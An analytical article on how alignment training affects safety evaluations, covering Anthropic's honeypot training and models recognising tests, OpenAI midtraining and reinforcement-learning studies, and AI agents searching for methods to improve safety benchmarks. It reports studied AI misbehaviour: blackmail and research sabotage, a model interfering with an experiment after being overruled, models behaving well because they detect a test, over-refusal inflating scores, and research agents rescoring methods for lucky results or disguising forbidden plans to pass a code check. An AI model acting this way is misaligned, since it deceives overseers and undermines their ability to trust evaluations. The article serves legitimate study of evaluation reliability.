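Nearly tripling the amount of honeypot data lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. The team matched this with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to name a figure, because it thinks the people responsible for the grid should decide.

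| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bad responses removed | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, better-reasoned responses | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude wrote these conversations in several steps. In the last, it compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, little better than with no extra training.

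### Results outside the honeypots

The honeypot results showed no clear difference between the model trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots and the one trained on advice, so Kutasov and colleagues also used an automated alignment assessment. An AI auditor holds long simulated conversations with the model, inventing users, tools and results, and an AI scores the transcripts for many kinds of misbehaviour. Many of the situations are unlike the honeypots.

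The model trained on advice scored best overall on this assessment, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report that honeypot training did not reduce misalignment on these measures. They call such training risky because it removes little misalignment while making it harder to detect.

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 22 per cent of difficult situations, and 2 per cent of difficult situations resemble the honeypots. Honeypot training lowers the rate to 1 per cent in situations that resemble the honeypots and to 20 per cent in the others. Advice training lowers the two rates to 1 and 8 per cent. Both models then score 1 per cent on the honeypots, but their overall rates are 19.6 and 7.9 per cent. The honeypot score was an accurate estimate of the overall rate before training, but afterwards it is far too low for both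 models and can't be used to tell that one is much safer than the other.

Kutasov and colleagues see a similar pattern in Anthropic's released models. They say Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from Anthropic's honeypot suite. Opus 4.5, which was trained instead on conversations with users about dilemmas, also had a rate of about zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the training scenarios.

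### How strong the evidence is

Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and used the honeypot score to see which worked, so the honeypots served as a validation set for every method, including the one using the advice data, and not as a held-out test. The fall from 22 to 1 per cent is far too large to result from choosing a version that scored well by chance. But the score covers only three families of scenario, and the search may have favoured data that happens to work on those three.

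The advice data also targeted the same behaviour as the test. The team generated it from a summary of what worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The situations in the data did not appear in the test, but the team already knew which fault they wanted to correct.

The separate assessment is better evidence because it covers far more than three kinds of scenario. However, the team used an older version of it. Claude models also often conduct and score Anthropic's audits, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the main audit of Opus 4.5. Because Claude also wrote the training data, an audit by Claude could miss a fault that the auditor and the data share.

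The comparison of released models is weaker, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in size and much of their training. Honeypot training did not stop a model from improving in other ways. Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models on every measure of harmful independent action in Anthropic's audit. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic names Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on honeypots, as the previous model that did best on its measure of overall misaligned behaviour. When the company repeated the comparison with auditors and scorers from several developers, an early version of Opus 4.5 did best on the safety measures, with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 close behind.

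Other changes in training probably account for much of that broad improvement. The Sonnet 4 experiments are more informative about honeypot training because all the models had the same starting point and differed mainly in the added data. They give good reason to think that a low honeypot score is no longer useful evidence after such training. The claim that the training does little good elsewhere has narrower support, which comes from one company's audit of versions of one model.

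A low honeypot score can mislead even when a developer has avoided training on honeypots. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would alter another model, and the project's leaders overrule the objection. Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Both models told the team each time, which makes the interference much less serious than blackmail or hidden sabotage, and no Claude model interfered secretly.

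These rates don't show how often Claude would interfere in general, because Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5 until they found interesting failures. They did not test Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, so the results can't show whether honeypot training made any difference.

### Recognising a test

A model may also pass a honeypot because it recognises the scenario as a test. Training on thousands of similar scenarios could make this more likely, because the model may learn to treat an email about a secret affair and an imminent shutdown as a signal to behave well.

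Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. In scenarios run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it said unprompted that it was being evaluated 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing 58 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish evaluations from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it seems to have become more likely to think about testing rather than better at detecting it.

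Anthropic could not fully explain the change, but expected it was related to new safety training on behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests. The training records support this, since remarks about being tested appeared mostly in scenarios where an AI agent faced a high-stakes ethical choice.

To find out how much this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic identified 14 directions in the model's internal activations that seemed related to fiction, fakery or testing. It then suppressed them one at a time and reran the honeypots.

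| Test scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots much like the training data | over 80% | about 11% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | over 40% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Framing for financial crimes | 10% | – | 0% | 0% |

The most effective direction undid about three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 on honeypots much like the training data, but only a small fraction on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test. Recognising a test therefore seems to have mattered most to the model's good behaviour in the scenarios closest to its training.

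The 8 to 9 per cent figure is probably somewhat high for that direction, because it is the largest of 14 results from the same 100 prompts. Most of the others were between 0 and 5 per cent. Suppressing a direction could also have damaged the model's judgement in general, although suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour. But the researchers may not have suppressed all of the recognition, and so may have underestimated its effect.

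Anthropic could no longer use the test to judge Haiku 4.5, which it had trained on similar scenarios. In a passage of the model's system card reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explains why it left out the full honeypot results. Haiku 4.5 had mentioned being tested so often, in all three families of scenario, that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

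For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypots and some other training material that it suspected of encouraging the model to mention tests. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. But the rate rose during training, and the final model mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5, though less often than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic suspects that the rest of the training also encouraged these mentions, because it taught the model to think about why a user might be asking something. A test is one reasonable explanation for a request that looks designed to provoke a bad answer.

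Suppressing recognition also had less effect on Opus 4.5. Misbehaviour rose slightly on the blackmail scenarios and not at all on the other two sets. Anthropic used different directions from those in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Even so, the company stopped treating the honeypots as its main evidence on this kind of misbehaviour, because the model so often mentions a test when responding to them.

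Training on honeypots therefore probably made Claude more likely to recognise a test, but it was not the only cause. Awareness of testing has kept growing since, and in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, Anthropic reports significantly more mentions of testing than in any earlier model, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. A cleaner experiment would compare the version of Sonnet 4 trained on honeypots with the version trained on advice, counting how often each mentions a test in scenarios that neither has seen.

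### Two studies at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers trained one version of a small model on 230,000 invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs that choose to behave well. They trained a second version on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

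The researchers tested the models on material increasingly unlike the documents. On the multiple-choice questions the documents were based on, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest. The differences were smaller on similar questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. On five of seven chat evaluations, the two models trained on these documents scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

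A developer who tested the model only on the questions closest to the documents would have concluded that training on documents about good AIs made it behave better. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem with the honeypots, at a different company and with a different kind of training.

Blackmail was one of the two exceptions among the chat evaluations. The model trained on documents about good AIs did best on it, but even the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped simply by making AI alignment more salient to the model. They may also have made the models more likely to recognise a test, but the experiment did not measure this.

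Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. If stories about badly behaved AIs can also reduce blackmail, that fall alone is weak evidence that the model absorbed the values in the documents. As further evidence, they found that training of this kind also improved scores on a short version of the automated assessment, and that the gains lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI's taught only reasoning and coding, which may be one reason the results differ.

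Another OpenAI team had more success by rewarding good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations on subjects such as health, law and engineering. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then compared the model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

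On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61, or about 20 percentage points. The team also used 53 evaluations that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built independently. The model improved on 44 of these, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The gain on the test most like the training data was therefore about twice the average gain on the independent ones, which was still substantial.

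When the team limited the new data to conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, which used impossible coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In another run, the team kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, and found no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations. The gains therefore came from rewarding the chosen traits, and practice on these conversations alone was not enough.

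Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may resemble the training more than they appear to. A test of cheating on code and a conversation about a doubtful medical claim both depend partly on honesty. This overlap differs from the one between Anthropic's synthetic honeypots and its test, because the training was supposed to produce a general tendency to be honest. A model that learned only how to behave in conversations about health would not have cheated less on code.

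The trained model's refusal rate on the alignment evaluations also rose, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. A cautious model can score well on many safety tests by declining to answer, but the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only the cases in which neither model refused. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, a small increase that users might still notice.

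To check whether the model was merely recognising tests, the team looked separately at 16 evaluations built from real conversations with users, which contain fewer signs of a test. The model improved on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. The overall average was 9.1 points, so the model must have improved by about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations, roughly three times as much. Test recognition could explain part of that difference, but the evaluations also differ in subject and in how much room they left for improvement. The 3.6-point figure is probably the better guide to how much users would benefit. Even that may not describe ordinary use, since OpenAI built at least one such evaluation from conversations that reliably drew deceptive answers from its models.

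## Searching against safety benchmarks while holding others back

A developer with a good test for misalignment can train models to pass it, or can keep it out of training and discard any model that fails. A simple calculation published in March 2025 shows why discarding may be much safer. Suppose 10 per cent of the models a developer might train would be aligned, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of them pass. The test also passes 90 of the 900 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

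Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalise failing the test. If a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training will probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Almost every model then passes, and a model that passes still has only about a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The 50 per cent figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10 per cent figure is a prediction about training, and it depends on passing the test being much easier than fixing the misalignment.

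Discarding models that fail doesn't help much if the test is weak and aligned models are rare. If 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2 per cent chance. Adding a second test can help a great deal, but only if its errors differ from the first test's. In the first example, another test of the same accuracy with independent errors would raise the chance from 50 to 90 per cent, while one that made exactly the same errors would leave it at 50.

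### When training on the test can still win

A published reply to this argument puts the calculation in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds of alignment before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on a test usually lowers the last ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may also produce a larger share of aligned models. The result is better overall if the odds before the test rise by a larger factor than the ratio falls. The last row of this table shows such a case, with invented numbers.

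| Use of the test | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Train on it, models learn only to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Train on it, models also improve | 40% | 90% | 30% | 67% |

In the last row, the ratio falls from 9 to 3, but the odds before the test rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. The developer also has to train fewer models to get one that passes, about two on average instead of between five and six, because the pass rate rises from 18 per cent in the first row to 54 per cent in the last. This matters because a company may be able to afford only one or two full training runs of its largest model.

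The reply suggests that training on a test is most likely to help early on, when the model is too weak to game it, especially if the values a model learns early tend to last. It also recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to decide which training methods to drop, instead of saving it for the final model. But some tests do harm as training targets. If a test counts the mistakes a model reports, a model can fail by being honest and pass by reporting none, so training on the test would reward concealment.

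The formula depends on quantities that nobody can yet measure for real models. To estimate how often misaligned models pass, a developer needs examples of misaligned models, but the sample will be missing those that already fool every available test.

### Candidates that share a flaw

Another objection is that the candidates are not independent. Models from one company share much of their data, code and design, so if one training method fails, similar methods probably will too.

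Suppose it is equally likely that 20 per cent of a developer's ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10 per cent, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training models until one passes will eventually get one, even if none of the ideas work. Averaged over the two possibilities, the model that finally passes has a 35 per cent chance of being aligned. If ten models have failed before it, the chance is only about 19 per cent, because so many failures suggest that none of the ideas work. A developer who reports that a model passed should also report how many failed first.

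In practice, developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next, which falls between discarding models that fail and training on the test. They usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first model that passes. AI agents can now run this search much faster than people can.

### A search run by AI agents

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each kind. Each agent repeated these steps for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving:

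1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far.
2. Propose a new training method and write the code for it.
3. Submit the code to another copy of Claude, which checks that it follows the rules.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program, which scores it and adds the result to the leaderboard.

The rules banned using benchmark data in training or imitating a stronger model's answers. The benchmarks therefore supplied no training examples, but they could still affect which methods the agents kept and what they tried next.

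Chen and colleagues divided their safety tests into three groups. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents optimised for three to five public benchmarks and could see their scores. The researchers held out one more benchmark, which they never mentioned to the agents. After the search, they used it to choose the best of the leading methods, which they acknowledge made it a validation set. The final test was Petri, an open-source tool that audits a model through simulated conversations, much as Anthropic's automated alignment assessment does. The researchers did not use Petri's scores to choose anything in these experiments.

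They measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, has closed 75 per cent of the gap. To combine several benchmarks, they used the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57 but the geometric mean is 40. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

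The best results on the optimised benchmarks appear in the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Misbehaviour | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures that reward unethical choices |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | Agents that use tools |
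| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | A different family of jailbreaks, with a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | European data protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from one of the optimised benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
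| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions, with repeated pushback |

For all ten, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The held-out scores were not used to select these methods, because the leaderboard was based on the agents' own benchmarks. The methods the researchers then chose for the final test beat the untrained model on Petri in almost every case and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

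Some held-out benchmarks differed more from the optimised ones than others did. For power seeking and privacy, the researchers held back part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising, so the items were new but the tasks were similar. The jailbreak test was more demanding because it had new attacks and a new grader.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the optimised ones. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure, and they treat lying on instruction as a separate problem. The gains therefore show that a method works on new examples of one kind of misbehaviour, but a model that improved might still lie for other reasons.

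Petri's scenarios also targeted the same mechanisms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and scored the audits, and a Claude model had designed the training methods, so the search and the final test may have had some of the same blind spots. This is less worrying than in Anthropic's honeypot experiments, where Claude wrote the training data, because here the rules forbade the agents from writing answers for the models to imitate, and most methods trained a model on its own outputs.

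### Optimising only one benchmark

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran some searches against only one. In the first, the agents tried to stop a model from following instructions hidden in the data it was processing. The best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark used in the search. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other.

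A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and together they scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3, 24.2 and 79.2 per cent of the gap on the three teams' respective benchmarks. When the researchers tried each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

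Refusing more often was one easy way to raise these scores. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests scored much higher than methods that did not.

| Optimised benchmark | Average gap closed, acceptable refusals | Average gap closed, too many refusals |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58 per cent. A separate check on refusals caught this, but the methods that passed it still failed to generalise.

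Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible. This fits the earlier finding that selecting pretraining text to resemble more benchmarks produced better results on other tasks. However, each benchmark a developer adds to the target is one fewer to hold out. A developer with six benchmarks for the same problem could optimise for five and hold out one, but that single independent result might be unusual by chance. For rarer kinds of misbehaviour with only one or two benchmarks, the developer has to choose between a narrow target and no independent test.

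### How much the winning scores overstate the gain

The winning score for each kind of misbehaviour was the best of about 150, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues say this biases the figures upwards but do not estimate by how much. For a rough estimate, suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the model's true score is 50 per cent. The sampling error is then about 3.5 percentage points. If the untrained model scored 30 per cent, that error is 5 per cent of the gap between 30 per cent and a perfect score. Combining three such benchmarks reduces it to about 3 per cent. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about 8 percentage points more of the gap than it does.

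The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality and were all tested on the same questions. An error of this size would hardly matter for deception, where the best method closed 82 per cent of the gap, but it could be a substantial part of the 26 per cent closed for sycophancy.

Selection also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers had chosen to work on. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. But the first figure averages the best result from each of several searches, while the second averages single attempts by people who never saw a score. The difference therefore reflects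 the benefit of consulting the benchmarks many times, as well as any difference in the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues also caution against treating the figures as a direct comparison.

They provide better evidence on the value of a high benchmark score. For two kinds of misbehaviour, they chose methods from different parts of the leaderboard and audited each method with 100 Petri conversations. They included only methods that passed the checks on general ability and improved scores on every optimised benchmark. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

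| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Following hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the improvement seen on Petri. The winner closed far more of the gap on the benchmarks but did no better than the middle method on deception. The method near the bottom improved the model's score on every optimised benchmark, yet made the model more deceptive than it was without training.

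One possible explanation is that the benchmarks stop being a good guide to behaviour once a method does fairly well on them. Another is that these small models are already about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Audit results may also still be improving, but too slowly for four methods to show it. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right. In each case, a rise in benchmark score from good to excellent would give a developer little reason to expect a safer model.

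In another experiment, the agents could train only with methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the winner of this search scored higher on the optimised benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary search, but it did worse on Petri, where it barely beat the untrained model. For power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the surprising method did much better on Petri. Without Petri, a developer would have picked the worse method for sycophancy and had no reason to prefer the better one for power seeking.

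### Cheating by the agents

Chen and colleagues also searched the records of the agents' work for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent scored the same method again in the hope of a luckier result. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, or described a forbidden plan in a way that might get it past the code check. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a method that the study reported.

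An agent that scores one method ten times and keeps the best score is exploiting noise on purpose. If it instead tries ten slightly different methods of equal quality and keeps the best, it gets the same inflation without breaking a rule. Any long search involves this second kind of selection, so banning repeated scoring removes only part of the problem.

The number of cheating attempts may be higher than 39, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning. However, Anthropic warns that later models may not reveal such plans.

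### Side effects just inside the limit

The agents also had to preserve the models' general abilities, so a method was rejected if it caused a statistically clear drop on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), GSM8K or IFEval (a test of instruction following). The ten winning methods mostly preserved performance on MMLU and GSM8K, but all ten lowered IFEval scores, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These methods still passed because the check used only 200 questions and could not distinguish drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points from chance.

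Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten cases is hard to explain that way, even though some of the searches started from the same model. The paper's first version described the methods as preserving general capability, and the later version changed this to "largely preserving".

A pass-or-fail check works less well inside a search than on a single model. If many methods trade some instruction following for a higher safety score, the best one that passes will tend to be close to the lowest level of instruction following the check allows. Some methods will also pass because of a lucky measurement. The agents did not have to look for this weakness, because choosing the highest safety score among the methods that pass is enough to produce it.

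Two longer searches show the same effect with refusals. Twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B, and another twelve spent a week on Qwen2.5-72B. They worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once and optimised the models' Petri scores directly, because running three to five benchmarks for each kind would have taken too long. The best accepted method for GLM-4-32B scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too much. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the refusal check.

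Both winners barely passed that check. The smaller model's result was right at the limit, and the larger model's cleared it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Either could easily fail on a new set of conversations. Chen and colleagues also measured refusals in the audit conversations, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, rather than on a separate set of ordinary requests. A model that had become too cautious with everyday users might therefore have passed.

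### When the audit became the target

The study's last experiment used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. As in the week-long searches, the agent optimised the model's Petri score. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

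The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment training. That comparison assumes the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect, but the evidence for this is the score the agent was trying to raise. Production training also had to prepare a model for far more than these ten kinds of misbehaviour. The paper states that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

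In the experiments on small models, Petri was a held-out test, with new scenarios and a scorer that the search had not used. In the Opus experiment, the same kind of audit determined both the winning dataset and its final score, so any error in the audit's judge would have affected both. The 65 per cent is also the best of more than 50 results. The released model's score was not selected this way, so the true difference between the two is probably somewhat larger than seven percentage points.

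The search rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, or made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more awareness of being tested. These checks should have ruled out some easy ways to raise the score. But they also used the audit conversations, so they were not independent of the target. The awareness check relies on what the model says, so it could miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

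The best independent evidence comes from the earlier experiments, in which methods the agents found using public benchmarks also improved Petri scores. A similar search could therefore plausibly bring real improvement in a larger model. The evidence is indirect because those searches had a different target and involved models with at most seven billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report no result for the Opus model on a benchmark kept out of the search.

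The researchers could run a stronger test fairly easily. They could compare the two versions of Opus 4.8 on the public benchmarks from the first experiments, which the agent did not optimise for, after replacing any that are too easy for such a capable model. They could also repeat the audit with new scenarios and with an auditor and judge from another company. If the two versions still had similar scores, the result would be much more convincing. Chen and colleagues have also not tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo what the model learned from 2,400 examples.

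Even a held-out test needs checking after training, because training against one detector can weaken others that had no part in it.

These questions matter more if companies rely on AI agents to align their successors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that a company could get badly misleading evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if its research agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues consider their own setting comparatively safe because they judge methods by benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This defence is reasonable for the experiments on small models, where a held-out benchmark and an unused audit could expose a bad method. It is weaker for the Opus experiment, in which an AI agent improved a more capable model's score on an audit and the researchers then judged the agent's success by that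 score.
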